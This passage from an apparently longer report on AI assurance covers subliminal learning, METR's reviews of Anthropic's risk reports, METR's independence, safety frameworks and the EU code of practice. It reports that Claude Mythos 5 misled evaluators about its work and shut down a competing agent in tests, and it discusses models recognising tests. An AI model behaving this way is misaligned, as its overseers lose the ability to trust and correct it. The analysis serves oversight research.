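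Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. The conclusion is convincing for the small open models they tested, but less so for the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works and the calculation above does not depend on LoRA. The fragility also makes the behaviour easy to miss in testing. An assessor who ran this student without a system prompt would see only a slight preference for wolves, even though the model mentions them almost every time under the prompt it was trained with. Test records therefore need to include the system prompt.

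Neither reading the lists of numbers nor using a search tool like OLMoTrace would reveal the trait, because the word "owl" never appears in the lists. Auditors need a record of which model generated which data, what base model it started from, and what instructions and settings it had. If a developer later finds that a teacher model was malicious, the developer can use this record to find the lists the teacher generated and every student trained on them, then check students with the same base model first. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

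A developer can keep such a record for data it generates on purpose. The EU's template for the public summary of training data already asks providers to name the models on the market that they used to generate data, though not to say which data came from which model. Nobody can complete the record for text collected from the web, since people have been posting unlabelled output from language models there for years.

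### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because so little can be traced, assurance about the most capable models depends mainly on their developers' arguments and whether outsiders find them convincing. The closest thing to certification is a set of reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR reviews the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but it does not issue certificates and cannot stop a release.

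The August 2026 report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" in February to "low". In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

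Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument about misalignment from eight claims, in much the same way as the safety case for SMIRK.

| Claim | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have a strong ability to do harm unnoticed | Unlikely |
| 2. Misalignment that Anthropic knows about causes harm | Low expected harm |
| 3. Severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and nobody has found it | Very unlikely |
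| 4. Severe misalignment appears only in some contexts, and nobody has found it | Low expected harm |
| 5. Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat | Yes |
| 8. Somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model | Low risk |

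Claim 6 is the weakest, so the argument depends heavily on claims 1 and 3. Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. None of the four alone supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, as when one network checks another. But a model that recognises one test and behaves well for it will probably recognise other tests too. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

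Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for a pilot review of the risk that Claude models might sabotage work, METR had also obtained extra evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but changed no conclusions.

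The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appear only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't check those examples.

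The reasons for judging a model safe matter as much as the judgment itself. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish an argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try. An inability argument is the easiest to test, but a developer can't reuse it for a more capable model, whereas an aircraft maker can often reuse evidence about an unchanged part.

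METR published two other reviews in 2026, both about the risk that AI automates research and development.

| Review | What METR could see | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May, on the February report | The report and additional non-public material | The risk was very low, but the report did not adequately support that |
| October, on misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
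| November, on automated research in the August report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In each review, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but criticised the reasons for it. In the May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do the research in question. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reviewer can find a small error like this only by comparing a summary with the underlying records.

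METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came with a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access for this study than in October, but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still describe the redactions in general terms and publish its main conclusions. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

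### How independent is METR?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay responds to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do with its regulator. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees to check a company of thousands, that some METR employees have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and that METR accepts free use of those companies' models, although it takes no cash from them. METR has also received money from a programme funded by an organisation that Anthropic investors largely support.

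Gyges's suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight is overstated, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called its evidence "far from adequate", as METR did. The point about authority is much stronger. An aircraft maker can't choose its regulator, and IEC 61508 expects a separate organisation to assess the most critical systems. METR is a separate organisation, but it works by invitation, and a company that dislikes its findings can publish its own reassuring report and not invite it back.

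### Company frameworks and the EU code of practice

Anthropic's risk reports follow from its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities would require which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so nearly half of what the criteria covered was not yet in any company's framework.

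Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a number, nobody could have chosen an integrity level for the valve. Most of the frameworks also gave no capability threshold at which development would pause, and no systematic way to search for unknown risks, such as ISO 21448 sets out for car makers. The scores apply to published policies, which are all that outsiders can hold a company to, though a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

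The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the code fills in a standard form for each model, keeps it up to date and retains past versions for ten years. The form covers the model's design, the computing power and energy used in training, and the training data. For the data, the company states what kinds of sources it used, how it obtained and selected the material, roughly how much there was, and how it checked for harmful content. The EU's AI Office can request these details.

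A developer that had used LAION-5B would have to disclose that some of its data came from the web and how it had filtered them. It would not have to keep a hash of each image, so no one could tell from the form whether the model had learned from an image at one of the 2,236 links. The code documents sources in broad categories, which is useful for copyright disputes and general oversight but much less detailed than the tracing Xwing could do for 724 pictures.

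For the most capable models, the code also requires companies to write a safety framework, report a model's risks to the AI Office before releasing it, report serious incidents, and have independent outsiders evaluate the model. Companies are exempt from outside evaluation in some cases, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. That exception may matter, since METR has only about 35 people. Still, under the code a regulator can ask about outside evaluation, whereas METR's reviews depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

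### No fixed operating domain

PilotEye's camera can produce more images than anyone could test, but its developers can list the weather, light and types of aircraft it will encounter, and test it in roughly those proportions. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what the tasks will be or how common each one will be. Users invent new tasks every week, and companies connect the model to email or payment systems after its release. Some people also deliberately search for inputs that make it fail.

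The developer could declare a narrow domain anyway and forbid everything else, but it would struggle to enforce the limit. Waymo can keep its cars out of places and weather they are not ready for, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish a student's question about pressure limits from the same question asked by an engineer standing next to a pressurized vessel.

Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can assess a general-purpose model by itself. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that assessors need a defined operating domain before they can judge an AI system's risks, and proposes defining one for each application. An integrity level, for example, depends on how much harm a failure could do, so no single level fits a model that both writes birthday poems and edits control software. On this view, a company that uses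 a language model to summarise maintenance logs should assess that use, treat the model as an untrusted component, and put conventional checks around it.

Other researchers think developers can adapt the methods to the model itself. Clymer and colleagues want them to write a safety case about a short list of catastrophes instead of every use. An inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause a catastrophe, then needs no operating domain, because a model that can't design a weapon under any conditions can't do so under unforeseen ones. Stelling and colleagues treat risk tolerances and named responsibilities as practices that transfer from other industries with little change.

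The two views conflict less than they seem to, since they concern different harms. A wrong summary of a maintenance log harms one plant, and its operators can set limits, test the model on their own logs and keep the relief valve. They need the supplier to tell them when the model changes so that they can repeat the tests. But no plant can assess whether a model might sabotage its developer's research or help thousands of strangers attack computer networks. Only the developer can make the case that it won't, and METR's reviews suggest that this case has held up so far mainly because of the models' limited abilities.
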